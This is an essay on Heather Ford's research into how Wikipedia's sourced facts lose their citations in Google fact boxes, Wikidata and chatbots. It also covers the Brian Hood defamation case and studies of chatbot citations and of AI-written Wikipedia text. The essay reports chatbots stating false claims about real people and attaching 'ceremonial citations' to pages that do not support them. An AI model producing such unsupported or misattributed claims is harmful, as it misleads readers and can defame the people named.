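# Heather Ford on generative AI, chatbots and Wikipedia

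## Heather Ford's work and the path from Wikipedia to chatbots

Heather Ford is a South African media scholar who studies how Wikipedia's volunteers decide what counts as a fact, and what happens to those facts when search engines, voice assistants and chatbots reuse them. She is a professor in the School of Communication at the University of Technology Sydney. She worries that chatbots take in Wikipedia's content and return it without its sources, which leaves readers unable to check or correct it. She had already spent years studying an older version of the same problem, the fact boxes in Google's search results.

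Ford started out as an activist. According to her profile at the University of Technology Sydney, she co-founded the South African branch of Creative Commons, an organisation that provides free licences authors can use to let others reuse their work. From 2006 to 2008 she ran iCommons, a non-profit started by Creative Commons. She also lists a past seat on the advisory board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. In *Heather Ford on Why Critical Wikipedia Research Is More Important Than Ever*, Ford (2025) recalls that she left for graduate school because she no longer thought open licences were "the key to liberation". While living in Johannesburg and then Nairobi, she had watched Wikipedia's editors reject articles about places outside the rich world. In January 2010, at a conference in Bangalore, she met the geographer Mark Graham, who later supervised her Oxford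 doctorate on Wikipedia, which she finished in 2015.

Despite her criticisms of Wikipedia, Ford called it "absolutely critical public knowledge infrastructure" at a Sydney panel reported in University of Technology Sydney's *Does Wikipedia know it all?* (2025).

### How one article settled what happened

MIT Press published Ford's book, *Writing the Revolution: Wikipedia and the Survival of Facts in the Digital Age*, in 2022. It follows one English Wikipedia article, on the 2011 Egyptian revolution, over a decade. The book's thesis, according to Penguin Random House's page for it, is that Wikipedia's facts often result from "protracted power struggles" over how people create data and who writes history. Ford told the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in an interview for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, that her approach comes from science and technology studies, which examines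 how scientists build knowledge.

In these struggles, almost anyone may edit an article, but the rules require editors to summarise and cite reliable published sources and not add their own analysis. A reader who doubts a sentence can check the citation, add a "citation needed" tag, rewrite the sentence, or raise the matter on the talk page, a discussion tab next to the article. Regular volunteers, who call themselves Wikipedians, watch articles and get an alert when somebody changes one. Another rule is that Wikipedia is not "a crystal ball", so editors should wait until an event's significance is generally known before they write about it.

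The Egyptian article strained that last rule from its first day. Ford explains in her summary of *Writing the Revolution* that a young democracy activist with the username The Egyptian Liberal drafted it the day before the protests of 25 January 2011, using an Agence France-Presse report of the plans. He published it at 3:26 pm, hours after the first crowds gathered. Ford writes in The Conversation's *Friday essay* that editors changed the article 130 times in the first 24 hours, and that 42 people joined its author. They quickly added citations, which helped protect the page from sceptics who thought it premature.

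For the next two weeks, experienced editors stopped newcomers from changing "protests" to "revolution" in the title, because such a significant change needs agreement on the talk page. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Within an hour the readership had tripled, from about 4,000 to 12,500, and over the day the number of editors rose from 25 to 84. One of them changed the title two hours after the resignation, while the talk-page discussion was still going on. Others repeatedly replaced "25 January – ongoing" with "25 January – 11 February" in the infobox, the panel of summary facts at the top right of an article. Six hours after the resignation, another editor renamed the article on Tunisia's uprising "Tunisian revolution", which made the Egyptian title look more natural.

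Ford argues that these editors chose and framed true statements to support one story, and that the crowd settled the title and the date before the official procedure had finished. Whether a revolution ends on the day a president resigns is a matter of judgement, and the army's 2013 coup makes the date look odder in hindsight.

Ford's evidence is detailed but narrow. She read hundreds of edits and many talk-page exchanges, and interviewed the leading editors, all for one article in one language. She calls Egypt an "anomaly": it was the biggest American news story of 2011, whereas many articles by Africans about African subjects struggled to survive on English Wikipedia. The case shows that a crowd can get ahead of Wikipedia's rules, but not how often this happens.

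According to the interviews, editors often learned of events from live video, then searched Google for a written report they could cite. Google's ranking of news sites therefore influenced the article before Google extracted any facts from it.

### From article to database

Two databases appeared the year after the revolution. One was Google's Knowledge Graph, which *Semantic Media* (Iliadis, Ford and colleagues, 2022) describes as a store of facts that Google draws on for quick answers. The other was Wikidata, an open database that the Wikipedia movement built with 1.3 million euros from donors including Google. Ford's main work on Wikidata is *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* (2023), a paper with Andrew Iliadis, a media scholar at Temple University. The paper explains that Wikidata was created to save labour. When Brazil elects a president, for example, a volunteer can enter the name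 once and have it appear in more than 300 language versions of Wikipedia.

To make that possible, Wikidata breaks knowledge into short statements, each made up of an item, a property and a value. One statement has "Douglas Adams" as its item, "educated at" as its property and "St John's College" as its value. Software can combine millions of these statements to answer questions nobody has written an article about, such as who the current US senators are, which party each belongs to and when each first took office. By 2023 Wikidata described more than 100 million items. *Wikidata's Worldview* (Iliadis and Gonzalez, 2025) still lists Google's Knowledge Graph and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa among the products that Wikidata supplies with data.

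Some editorial decisions do not fit into three-part statements. Ford and Iliadis retell a case from Ford's book about *Night*, Elie Wiesel's account of the concentration camps. An editor named SarahSV had deliberately left the "genre" field of the English infobox empty, because scholars disagree about the genre and Holocaust deniers call the book a novel. The database had no way to record that the blank was deliberate. A Wikidata bot treated it as missing information and filled it with "autobiographical novel", copied from Italian Wikipedia. SarahSV could not work out how to remove the phrase, or easily see when it had been added.

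Facts can also lose their citations when they are copied from Wikipedia into Wikidata. Bots did most of this copying, and where they recorded a source at all, it was often a whole edition, such as "Italian Wikipedia", rather than the book or newspaper that the article cited. Wikipedia's licence requires attribution, but Wikidata's lets anyone reuse its contents without credit, so a fact can legally lose its source when it passes from one to the other.

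In February 2011, the revolution's end date appeared in a Wikipedia article full of citations and breaking-news warnings, while editors argued over it. Ford reports that the same date and the article's title now appear in search engines' fact boxes and in virtual assistants' spoken answers. Google's software copies such facts from infoboxes, often without their citations. It does so without understanding them, and for several years Google's box on the revolution included the words "Deaths section below" after the casualty figures, referring to a part of the Wikipedia article that wasn't in the box.

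Ford and her former supervisor had examined this step more closely some years earlier. In *Provenance, power and place*, Ford and Graham (2016) describe searching Google for the city of Oxford on 22 August 2016. The box gave a population figure with no source. English Wikipedia showed a different, more recent number, so Google had probably kept a figure from an older version of the article, but users had no way to find out. At the time, half of all statements in Wikidata had no reference, and about 30 per cent cited Wikipedia without naming an article. *Semantic Cities* (Graham 2016) describes how the two also compared a more contentious subject, Jerusalem, in the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedias with its entries in Wikidata, Google and another database, Freebase. A single fact box can show only one account of a disputed city, even when each language edition has its own.

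Ford and Graham explain what users lost in the move from Wikipedia to Google with an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who judged development by what people are actually able to do. Somebody in Oxford who doubted the population figure on Wikipedia could check its source, edit it or argue about it. On Google, the same person could click a link marked "Wrong?" but would get no reply. The lack of a reply is a sounder complaint than Ford and Graham's further claim that users cannot tell Google whether a fact is accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their own screenshots of the link.

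### From database to chatbot

Ford set out her view of the next step in October 2023, in a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst called "Is the Web Eating Itself?". Much of what is known of the talk comes from *Heather Ford*, a blog post that her host, Ethan Zuckerman, wrote the same day. Zuckerman is an old friend of Ford's who wrote the foreword to her book. Most of the post is his paraphrase, and it includes at least one error, Ford's or his, which is the claim that Google pays a licence fee for Wikidata. A reader pointed out below the post that Wikidata is free to everyone, and that Google instead has a contract with Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid data service.

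According to Zuckerman, Ford thinks the decisive change in search came with the Knowledge Graph. Google had previously offered a list of pages that might contain the answer, but now it could give a single answer in its own "voice", and people began to credit the fact to Google rather than Wikipedia. She considers ChatGPT a second, equally profound shift.

The reason is how a large language model works. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, including Wikipedia, by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. The model answers a question by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece. A chatbot asked when the Egyptian revolution ended will probably give 11 February 2011, because so much of its training text puts that date close to those words. But the model has no row containing "end date: 11 February",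 and no field beside it for a source.

Ford therefore holds that language models represent knowledge in an entirely different way from a knowledge graph. This was one of her two overriding concerns, along with verifiability, Wikipedia's rule that readers must be able to check its claims. Her earlier work with Graham shows why the distinction matters. When Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues proposed a web of linked data in 2001, they wanted software to produce evidence of where each statement came from. A knowledge graph can hold that evidence. If Google's fact boxes lack it, someone chose not to carry it over or not to display it, and could reverse that choice. A language model on its own loses the connection between statements and their sources during training, and changing the display can't restore it.

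Ford's example of the harm was Brian Hood, the mayor of a small town near Melbourne, who was considering a defamation suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had repeatedly described him as guilty of a financial fraud that he had in fact exposed. Somebody can correct an error like that in a database by finding the entry that contains it. In a language model, the error comes from associations between words across many documents, and the names and the crime can all be right while the relation between them is wrong.

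Ford has not always made this distinction so firmly. Only a month before the talk, she and Iliadis published a paper that grouped Google's fact boxes, Apple's Siri, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard together as applications powered by knowledge graphs. That description suits the fact boxes but is a poor one for ChatGPT, which learned mainly from running text. The talk gives the better account.

Chatbots have also changed since then, and many now search the web before they answer and link to the pages they found. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) counts Wikipedia among the sources that generative AI cites most often. For those answers, the third stage is less bleak than it looked in 2023, because a reader who wants to check when the revolution ended may have a link to the article, and from there can reach the talk page where people argued over the date. But a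 link is weaker than a citation in an article, since the model may have drawn the sentence partly from its training rather than entirely from the page.

### Ford's work on AI since 2023

Ford's research on generative AI overlaps with her work on Wikidata, and several of the projects ran side by side.

- July 2023 to October 2024: with Michael Davis and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, Ford examined whether Wikipedia's policies could cope with generative AI. The Wikimedia Research Fund paid for the project, which University of Technology Sydney's *Improving Wikimedia resilience* describes.
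- October 2023: she gave the Amherst talk, "Is the Web Eating Itself?".
- By July 2025: she held a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council to study AI answer systems, meaning chatbots, smart speakers and other products that give one composed reply. Heggart, in *Congratulations to Associate Professor Heather Ford*, quotes its aim, to "reclaim the human" in these systems by mapping the people whose knowledge goes into them.
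- July 2025: Ford and nine co-authors launched a manifesto of ten principles for research on Wikipedia and its sister projects. It grew out of a meeting in Brisbane in June 2024, as Jankowski, Ford and colleagues (2025), in *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research*, recount.
- Late 2025: she presented a paper on what Wikipedia's volunteers fear from generative AI. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces her summary, which runs from unreliable text to the exploitation of editors' labour.

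## Verifiability as a reader's right to trace and challenge a claim

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires all material in an article to be attributable to reliable published sources, so that readers can check that it "is not just made up". Wiki Education, which trains university students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that a reader who clicks through to the cited source should find the claim there.

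A claim can pass this test and still be false, because newspapers and books contain errors that an article can repeat faithfully. A true claim can also fail it. In February 2011, somebody in the middle of Cairo could know exactly what had happened there and have nothing to cite until a news agency published a report.

According to Zuckerman, Ford interprets the policy as giving readers a right to meaningfully sourced information and editors a responsibility to supply the sources. She argues that this supports accuracy, accountability, critical digital literacy and, above all, agency, meaning ordinary people's power to challenge and change what they read.

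Ford's idea of verifiability goes beyond copyright, because a company could license every text it uses and still give answers that nobody can check. Zuckerman also distinguishes it from academic credit. He writes that scholars cite mainly to acknowledge other people's work, whereas Ford wants sources so that readers can dispute a claim and rewrite it if necessary. A chatbot that puts only the word "Wikipedia" under its answer gives credit but doesn't tell the reader which article to open.

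Ford's argument about chatbots starts from the premise that people can challenge a claim effectively only if they can trace it. She argues that because chatbots break the link between a claim and its source, their users lose the power to correct errors and their part in making public knowledge. Her late-2025 summary of volunteers' concerns, which Bjork-James reproduces, contains the same reasoning and adds another consequence, "information pollution" on Wikipedia and beyond.

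### How Brian Hood's dispute ended

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor in Ford's 2023 talk, had been chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. In 2005 he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. Years later, he learned of ChatGPT's false account from members of the public, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in Ballarat, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. Some were entirely right about names, dates and places, but they were followed by the false statement that he had gone to jail for 30 months.

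Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice. By his account, the company ignored it, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy. Meanwhile, Hood took his story to the press. OpenAI eventually corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when someone asked about him.

Accounts differ on how Hood's case ended. Hood told The Courier that he dropped it because it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a quiet settlement and quoted Hood's lawyer on "the need for transparency of sources". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) dates the resolution to April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. All three accounts report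 that OpenAI acted to stop the false answers, and none mentions a court ruling.

In December 2024, Ars Technica's reporters found that typing "Brian Hood" into ChatGPT in any context ended the conversation. OpenAI's filter blocked the true story along with the false one, so users could not learn from ChatGPT that Hood was the whistleblower.

A trial might not have helped him much. Wilding (2024), a media law scholar at Ford's university, noted that Hood would have had to prove that the answer reached enough people to justify substantial damages. Another man, Mark Walters, sued OpenAI over a false answer and lost. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that one reason was that the person who received the answer had not believed it.

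Hood's experience supports Ford's conclusion better than her premise. He knew that he hadn't been to jail, and he got the claim suppressed without learning where it came from. His problem was that he couldn't correct it himself. If the sentence had appeared on Wikipedia, any editor could have deleted it for lack of a source. A source would have mattered more to the strangers who asked ChatGPT about him, since they had no other reason to doubt one wrong sentence among several right ones.

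### Whether readers use sources

People can challenge a claim without knowing its origin, so the premise is too strong in the form Zuckerman reports. A reader can check a city's population against a census without knowing where a chatbot got its number. But without a citation, the reader has to find a suitable source and work out whether the two figures measure the same thing, which makes challenges slower and rarer.

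Few people open Wikipedia's references, which is a more awkward fact for Ford. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of English Wikipedia used citations over four weeks in spring 2019 (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 per cent of page views overall and 0.13 per cent on mobile devices. In those four weeks, nobody clicked on 93 per cent of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited.

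These figures understate how much people use citations. Desktop readers more often hover over a footnote, which displays the reference on the same page. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded anyone who edited Wikipedia during the study, the people most likely to check a source in order to correct something. Readers clicked citations more often in short and poor-quality articles, where they had more reason to look elsewhere. Because Wikipedia is so large, even this low rate came to more than 14 million clicks in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on its readers.

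Ford's argument doesn't depend on most readers checking sources, because a single sceptic who checks a source and corrects a Wikipedia article corrects it for everyone who reads it afterwards. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so a user who spots a mistake can usually correct it only in that conversation. Hood needed OpenAI to change the product to stop other people getting the same story.

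Chatbot users may not check sources much either. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is a self-reported share of users, so it can't be compared directly with Wikipedia's rate per page view.

### Whether chatbots' links support their answers

Many chatbots now search the web, which weakens Ford's claim that they break the connection between a statement and its source, but how often they search varies a great deal. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT searched the web for about 6 per cent of its replies, and the share was growing. Many of the other replies presumably needed no source. Yet when the researchers gave the same 1,000 prompts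 to several companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A user's chance of getting a source therefore depends heavily on the product.

Even when a chatbot provides links, the linked pages may not contain its claims. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. In 31 per cent there was a significant sourcing problem, where the cited page did not support the claim, the answer had no source, or it credited the wrong organisation.

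One of Gemini's answers shows how hard it can be for readers to trace a claim. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for another fault, citations that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

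The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), misleadingly applied the 45 per cent figure to misrepresentation. An answer could count towards that figure merely for lacking a source, and only 20 per cent of answers had major accuracy problems. Gemini also raised the average, with serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The journalists had begun their questions by asking for material from their own broadcaster where possible, and the researchers suspect that this prompted some of Gemini's false credits.

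The results are also ageing. The BBC had run an earlier round of tests, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Newer models still cite pages that do not support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations, then used another model to compare each sentence with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls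 from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Onweller and colleagues' method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. The judging model also failed any claim whose support was unclear.

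Amani and colleagues looked at a wider range of possible sources for each claim. In answers that used web search, the citation next to a claim supported it 30 to 46 per cent of the time. Another citation in the same answer supported some of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53 per cent of claims matched a page that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. At least 15 to 20 per cent matched nothing the chatbot had found, and these claims were the least accurate. Invented links were rare, at 1 to 2 per cent.

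Claims that rest on uncited pages complicate Ford's account of how language models lose their sources. The software had those pages when it wrote its answers and could in principle have cited them. This loss is more like the missing citations in Google's fact boxes than the loss of sources in training, and developers could fix much of it.

A link that doesn't support its claim is still useful to readers who open it, because they can see the problem. Readers who don't open it may be worse off than with no link at all, since a working link to a relevant page looks like evidence. Ford's claim that chatbots break the link between a statement and its source was nearly right for the ChatGPT of 2023. For chatbots that search, it now holds for a large share of statements, and users can't tell which ones without checking.

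### AI-written text inside Wikipedia

Editors bring the same fault into Wikipedia when they paste in a chatbot's text. Wiki Education has unusually good evidence of this because it brings in about 19 per cent of English Wikipedia's new active editors and can review their work. Its January 2026 review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, covers 3,078 new articles from its programmes from 2022 onwards. Staff ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

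The staff had expected invented sources, but only 7 per cent of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed verification because a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. The staff could not tell whether such sentences were true. They concluded that verifying AI-written articles would take far longer than researching and writing them from scratch, which supports the more modest version of Ford's premise.

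The review, however, gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Newcomers also misread sources without a chatbot's help, so the review can't show how much worse AI text is than a student's own. Carelessness alone is still unlikely to explain the failures in the flagged articles, since nearly every cited sentence in most of them failed verification.

Wiki Education began warning participants by email whenever Pangram flagged their text. In its mid-2026 update, Wiki Education reports that Pangram was flagging just over 10 per cent of its students' contributions, down from a peak in spring 2025. Most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises. If flagged text reaches a live article, staff remove it and ask the editor to quote a supporting paragraph for each claim. Editors who can do so may restore the text. This comes close to Ford's idea of an editor's duty,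 because the editor has to supply the evidence but doesn't have to prove who or what wrote the text.

English Wikipedia's rules have become stricter. Bjork-James records that by January 2026 they barred the use of language models to write new articles from scratch. They also allowed new pages to be deleted without discussion if they had obvious signs of unreviewed AI text, such as references that don't exist. That rule would miss most of the bad articles in Wiki Education's sample, because their sources were real. In March 2026 the volunteers adopted a broader guideline that bans adding chatbot text to articles, except for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting.

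Enforcing the ban depends on recognising AI-generated text, and Wiki Education admits that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses. Language models can also help with checking. Bjork-James describes a test in which the editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in each day's featured article, a category Wikipedia's volunteers reserve for their best work, for a month. It suggested 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38.

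### Missing citations in Wikidata

Ford conceded in her 2023 talk that verifiability was declining within the Wikimedia movement too. She pointed to the many Wikidata statements without meaningful citations, a problem she and Graham had measured in 2016. Wikipedia's own plugin for ChatGPT also gave users no citations at the time.

The concession makes her case less one-sided. Some facts had lost their sources when they were added to Wikidata, before any chatbot used them. A chatbot that correctly cited Wikidata for such a fact would still send its user to a page with no source to check. Better links from AI companies would not solve this problem until somebody added the missing reference, which any volunteer can do.

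## Whether chatbots weaken the community that writes Wikipedia

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to add missing references and make every other repair. When Ford and her colleagues asked volunteers about generative AI, many feared that it would spread errors, but their main worry was that people would stop coming to Wikipedia.

These conversations were part of Ford's Wikimedia-funded project with Michael Davis and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. According to UTS, Ford's university, the three researchers and their assistant, Tim Koskie, gathered views from Wikimedia practitioners and AI experts, reviewed academic and other literature, and analysed how Wikipedia vets automated tools. They were concerned that misinformation or vandalism might be added faster than editors could remove it, especially outside the English edition, and that readers might switch to chatbots and AI search.

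In *Chasing the AI ball over the wall*, an early 2024 UTS newsletter piece, Koskie wrote that Wikipedians were sharing ways to spot AI content, such as looking for extra fingers in pictures, just as newer tools were getting better at drawing hands.

Ford's summary of the volunteers' concerns, which Bjork-James reproduces, has five headings:

- Reliability: AI tools could fill Wikipedia with errors, inventions and bias that editors find hard to check.
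- Equality: the tools do not work in every language, and in small editions a handful of editors could lose control of the content to machines.
- Exploitation: AI companies profit from open content and from editors' unpaid work.
- Sustainability: people may turn to AI for information, which threatens Wikipedia's long-term survival.
- Verifiability: readers lose the link between a claim and its source.

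These categories of worry are not survey results, so they can't show how common each one was. In a 2025 UTS newsletter, Davis calls sustainability the "overriding concern" of the Wikimedians he and Ford had met two years earlier. *An endangered species*, a separate study that used interviews with experts, also discusses sustainability and found that Wikipedia's exact role in training language models was unclear.

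Ford and Davis attended Wikimania, the volunteers' annual conference, in Singapore in August 2023, and Zuckerman writes that Ford found the Wikimedians there generally optimistic. Some thought that a project to collect all human knowledge could only benefit from more knowledge, or that the tools would help non-native speakers write in English. Others hoped that Wikipedia could build a better language model of its own, with verifiable information. People at the Wikimedia Foundation, which had used machine learning since 2017, tended not to feel threatened. But some people feared that their work would become "mere fodder" for AI.

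Davis's report on the same conference is gloomier, but the two accounts are compatible, since an editor can welcome a writing tool and still fear its effect on Wikipedia's audience. People who travel to Singapore for a Wikipedia conference are unusually committed to the site, so their mood may not have been typical. Editors of the German edition later voted 208 to 108, in February 2026, for a complete ban on text that language models had generated or edited, according to Wikimedia Deutschland.

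### The feared loop

For most of Wikipedia's history, editors wrote articles, Google ranked them highly, and a few of the readers who arrived became editors or gave money when they saw a fundraising banner. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) call this a knowledge loop in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper that Wikimedia's Swiss branch commissioned. They argue that AI is breaking the loop.

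In a 2023 UTS newsletter published soon after Wikimania, Davis described how the loop could run backwards. People get Wikipedia's information from a search page or chatbot and no longer know where it came from. They visit less, so donations fall and editors gradually leave. With fewer editors, errors last longer and articles go out of date. Later language models then learn from the worse articles. Davis compared this to a snake eating its own tail, but he thought private companies ending up in control of knowledge was both more likely and worse.

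Editors might also leave before readers do. *Death by AI*, a theoretical paper, predicts that volunteers will contribute less because they see less need for their work and more competition from machines. Koskie noticed that volunteers also become discouraged when they have to clean up text that nobody wrote in good faith.

Every step in this loop is plausible, but the evidence is much better for the first one than for the rest.

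### Readers

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, looked for an early effect. They chose six languages whose speakers could generally use ChatGPT (English, Arabic, Italian, Swedish, Swahili and Urdu) and six from countries where it was unavailable (Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese). They collected each edition's page views, visitors, edits and editors from January 2021 to January 2024, and used a regression to estimate how much each measure changed after ChatGPT launched, allowing for the day of the week and the time of year.

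In *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth*, Bayer (2024) reports that Wikipedia page views rose in five of the six languages where ChatGPT was available, by between 10.2 per cent in Swedish and 18.3 per cent in Arabic. They also rose in five of the six languages where it was not available, and mostly by more, including 20.0 per cent in Uzbek, 20.7 per cent in Vietnamese and 30.3 per cent in Farsi. Reeves and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT might have slowed Wikipedia's growth where people could use it.

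That "might" is necessary because wars, new laws and cheaper phones also change how many people read Wikipedia in a given language, and the two groups of countries differ in all of these. Bayer objected that the regression could not separate ChatGPT's effect from trends already under way. One version of the paper includes a term for the passage of time, which answers part of his objection. He also could not tell whether the page views included automated visits. In addition, people could get around the ban with a virtual private network, and four of the six countries gained official access in November 2023.

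A bigger limitation is that the data stop in January 2024, before Google began putting AI-written overviews above its search results. On 1 October 2025, King's College London's press release about the study, *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025), still reported no sign of reduced usage. Later that month, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that readership was falling.

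Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8 per cent in 2025, and by an average of 11.7 per cent in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the current records began in 2015. Bayer recalls that the editor Barkeep49 told the *New York Times* in July 2023 that things might be fine for three years and then "drop off a cliff" in the fourth or fifth. The decline so far is less steep than that, but he was right not to be reassured by the early figures.

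The decline came largely from search engines sending fewer visitors. Between 2022 and 2025, search's share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48 to 36 per cent. Google sent 22 per cent fewer visits, which Tarkowski and Valdelli report accounts for virtually all of the lost human traffic. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that people who read AI overviews visit the listed sources half as often. Davis notes that some large news sites have lost more than 30 per cent of their traffic, which suggests a cause outside Wikipedia.

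AI answers are therefore probably a large part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated their share. The Foundation's Marshall Miller also blames social media. Younger people increasingly prefer video, and those who look things up on a video app stop arriving from Google even if they never see an AI overview. The counts are also uncertain because some scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, imitate human readers. When the Foundation gets better at detecting them, the human count can fall even if no readers have left.

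Those scrapers raise Wikipedia's costs while it loses readers. Bots account for 35 per cent of Wikipedia's traffic but 65 per cent of the requests that use the most resources. Servers can answer requests for popular articles from a stored copy, but scrapers also request obscure pages, which the servers have to fetch afresh. The bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's content has grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mainly because scrapers copy images and other files from its media library, Wikimedia Commons.

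Tarkowski and Valdelli write that bot traffic "continues to grow", but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Bots that identify themselves made 5.9 billion views in October 2023 and 3.5 billion in March 2026, and traffic from unidentified bots has also dropped since a peak in September 2025. Bots, which don't respond to fundraising banners, are a heavy, lasting burden, but they don't seem to be out of control.

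### Editors

A loss of readers may not lead to a loss of editors. Tarkowski and Valdelli want the movement to act quickly, so they have every reason to stress the danger, yet they describe a loss of editing due to AI as "more hypothetical" than the loss of readers. They also acknowledge that nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from the old loop with Google. Nobody can therefore say how many editors, or how much in donations, Wikipedia loses when it loses a billion page views.

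Reeves and colleagues found little evidence of change in editing. Most of their results for edits were not statistically significant, and the significant ones conflicted, with a rise of 23.7 per cent in Arabic and a fall of 21.8 per cent in Urdu. But when articles are compared with each other, newly created, popular ones whose content overlapped with what ChatGPT could write lost more views and edits after its launch than dissimilar ones did. Editing can apparently fall along with readership on some subjects even when an edition's totals look steady.

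Some of Wikipedia's staffing problems are older than chatbots. Administrators are experienced volunteers with extra powers to settle disputes and stop vandals, and the number of active ones has been declining on the larger Wikipedias since 2018, with some exceptions. Four Wikimedia Foundation researchers presented that finding in February 2025, according to the Foundation's *Wikimedia Research/Showcase*. The decline began four years before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have started it, though it could make it worse.

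Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the example that worries people most. Reeves and colleagues cite an estimate that English-language questions there fell by 16 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, with no such effect in Russian and Chinese, where ChatGPT was unavailable. Gordon Burtch of Boston University compared the site with Reddit's communities for software developers, using data from October 2021 to March 2023. Stack Overflow lost visits and questions, especially on topics ChatGPT handles well, while activity on Reddit did not decline. Burtch thinks Reddit's stronger social ties protected it.

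Wikipedia's regular editors know one another from talk pages and conferences, and they still have reasons to write when a chatbot can answer readers' questions. Someone who cares about the history of Nairobi still wants the article to be right, whereas a programmer who gets a working answer from ChatGPT no longer needs Stack Overflow. But Burtch found that Stack Overflow's losses were concentrated among newer users, and newcomers are the people Wikipedia would lose if readers stopped visiting.

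The readers who switch to chatbots may not be the ones who would have edited Wikipedia. Most people use Wikipedia to look up a fact, and a chatbot can replace that kind of visit more easily than an evening of reading around a subject. But someone who looks up a fact and finds that it's wrong may start editing.

Replacing lost recruits would be difficult. In a field experiment that Yan Chen of the University of Michigan presented to the Foundation, researchers invited experts to contribute to Wikipedia. When the invitation indicated that an article matched the expert's field, 51 per cent expressed interest, compared with 45 per cent when it did not. But none of the messages had a significant effect on what the experts contributed. A fall in recruitment would also take years to show, because today's experienced editors joined long ago.

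### Articles and later models

The last part of the loop has the least support. Wiki Education's reviews show that AI-written text is getting into Wikipedia, but *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the effect of language models on Wikipedia articles at only about 1 per cent in certain categories. That figure measures the models' influence on the text, not the number of errors, and it doesn't show whether articles are decaying because editors have left.

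In her 2023 talk, Ford also raised the possibility of model collapse. A language model reproduces common patterns better than rare ones. If developers train each new model on the previous one's output, uncommon facts and phrasings gradually drop out, and each model's mistakes become training data for the next. Wikipedia would matter because it is a large supply of text that people wrote and checked.

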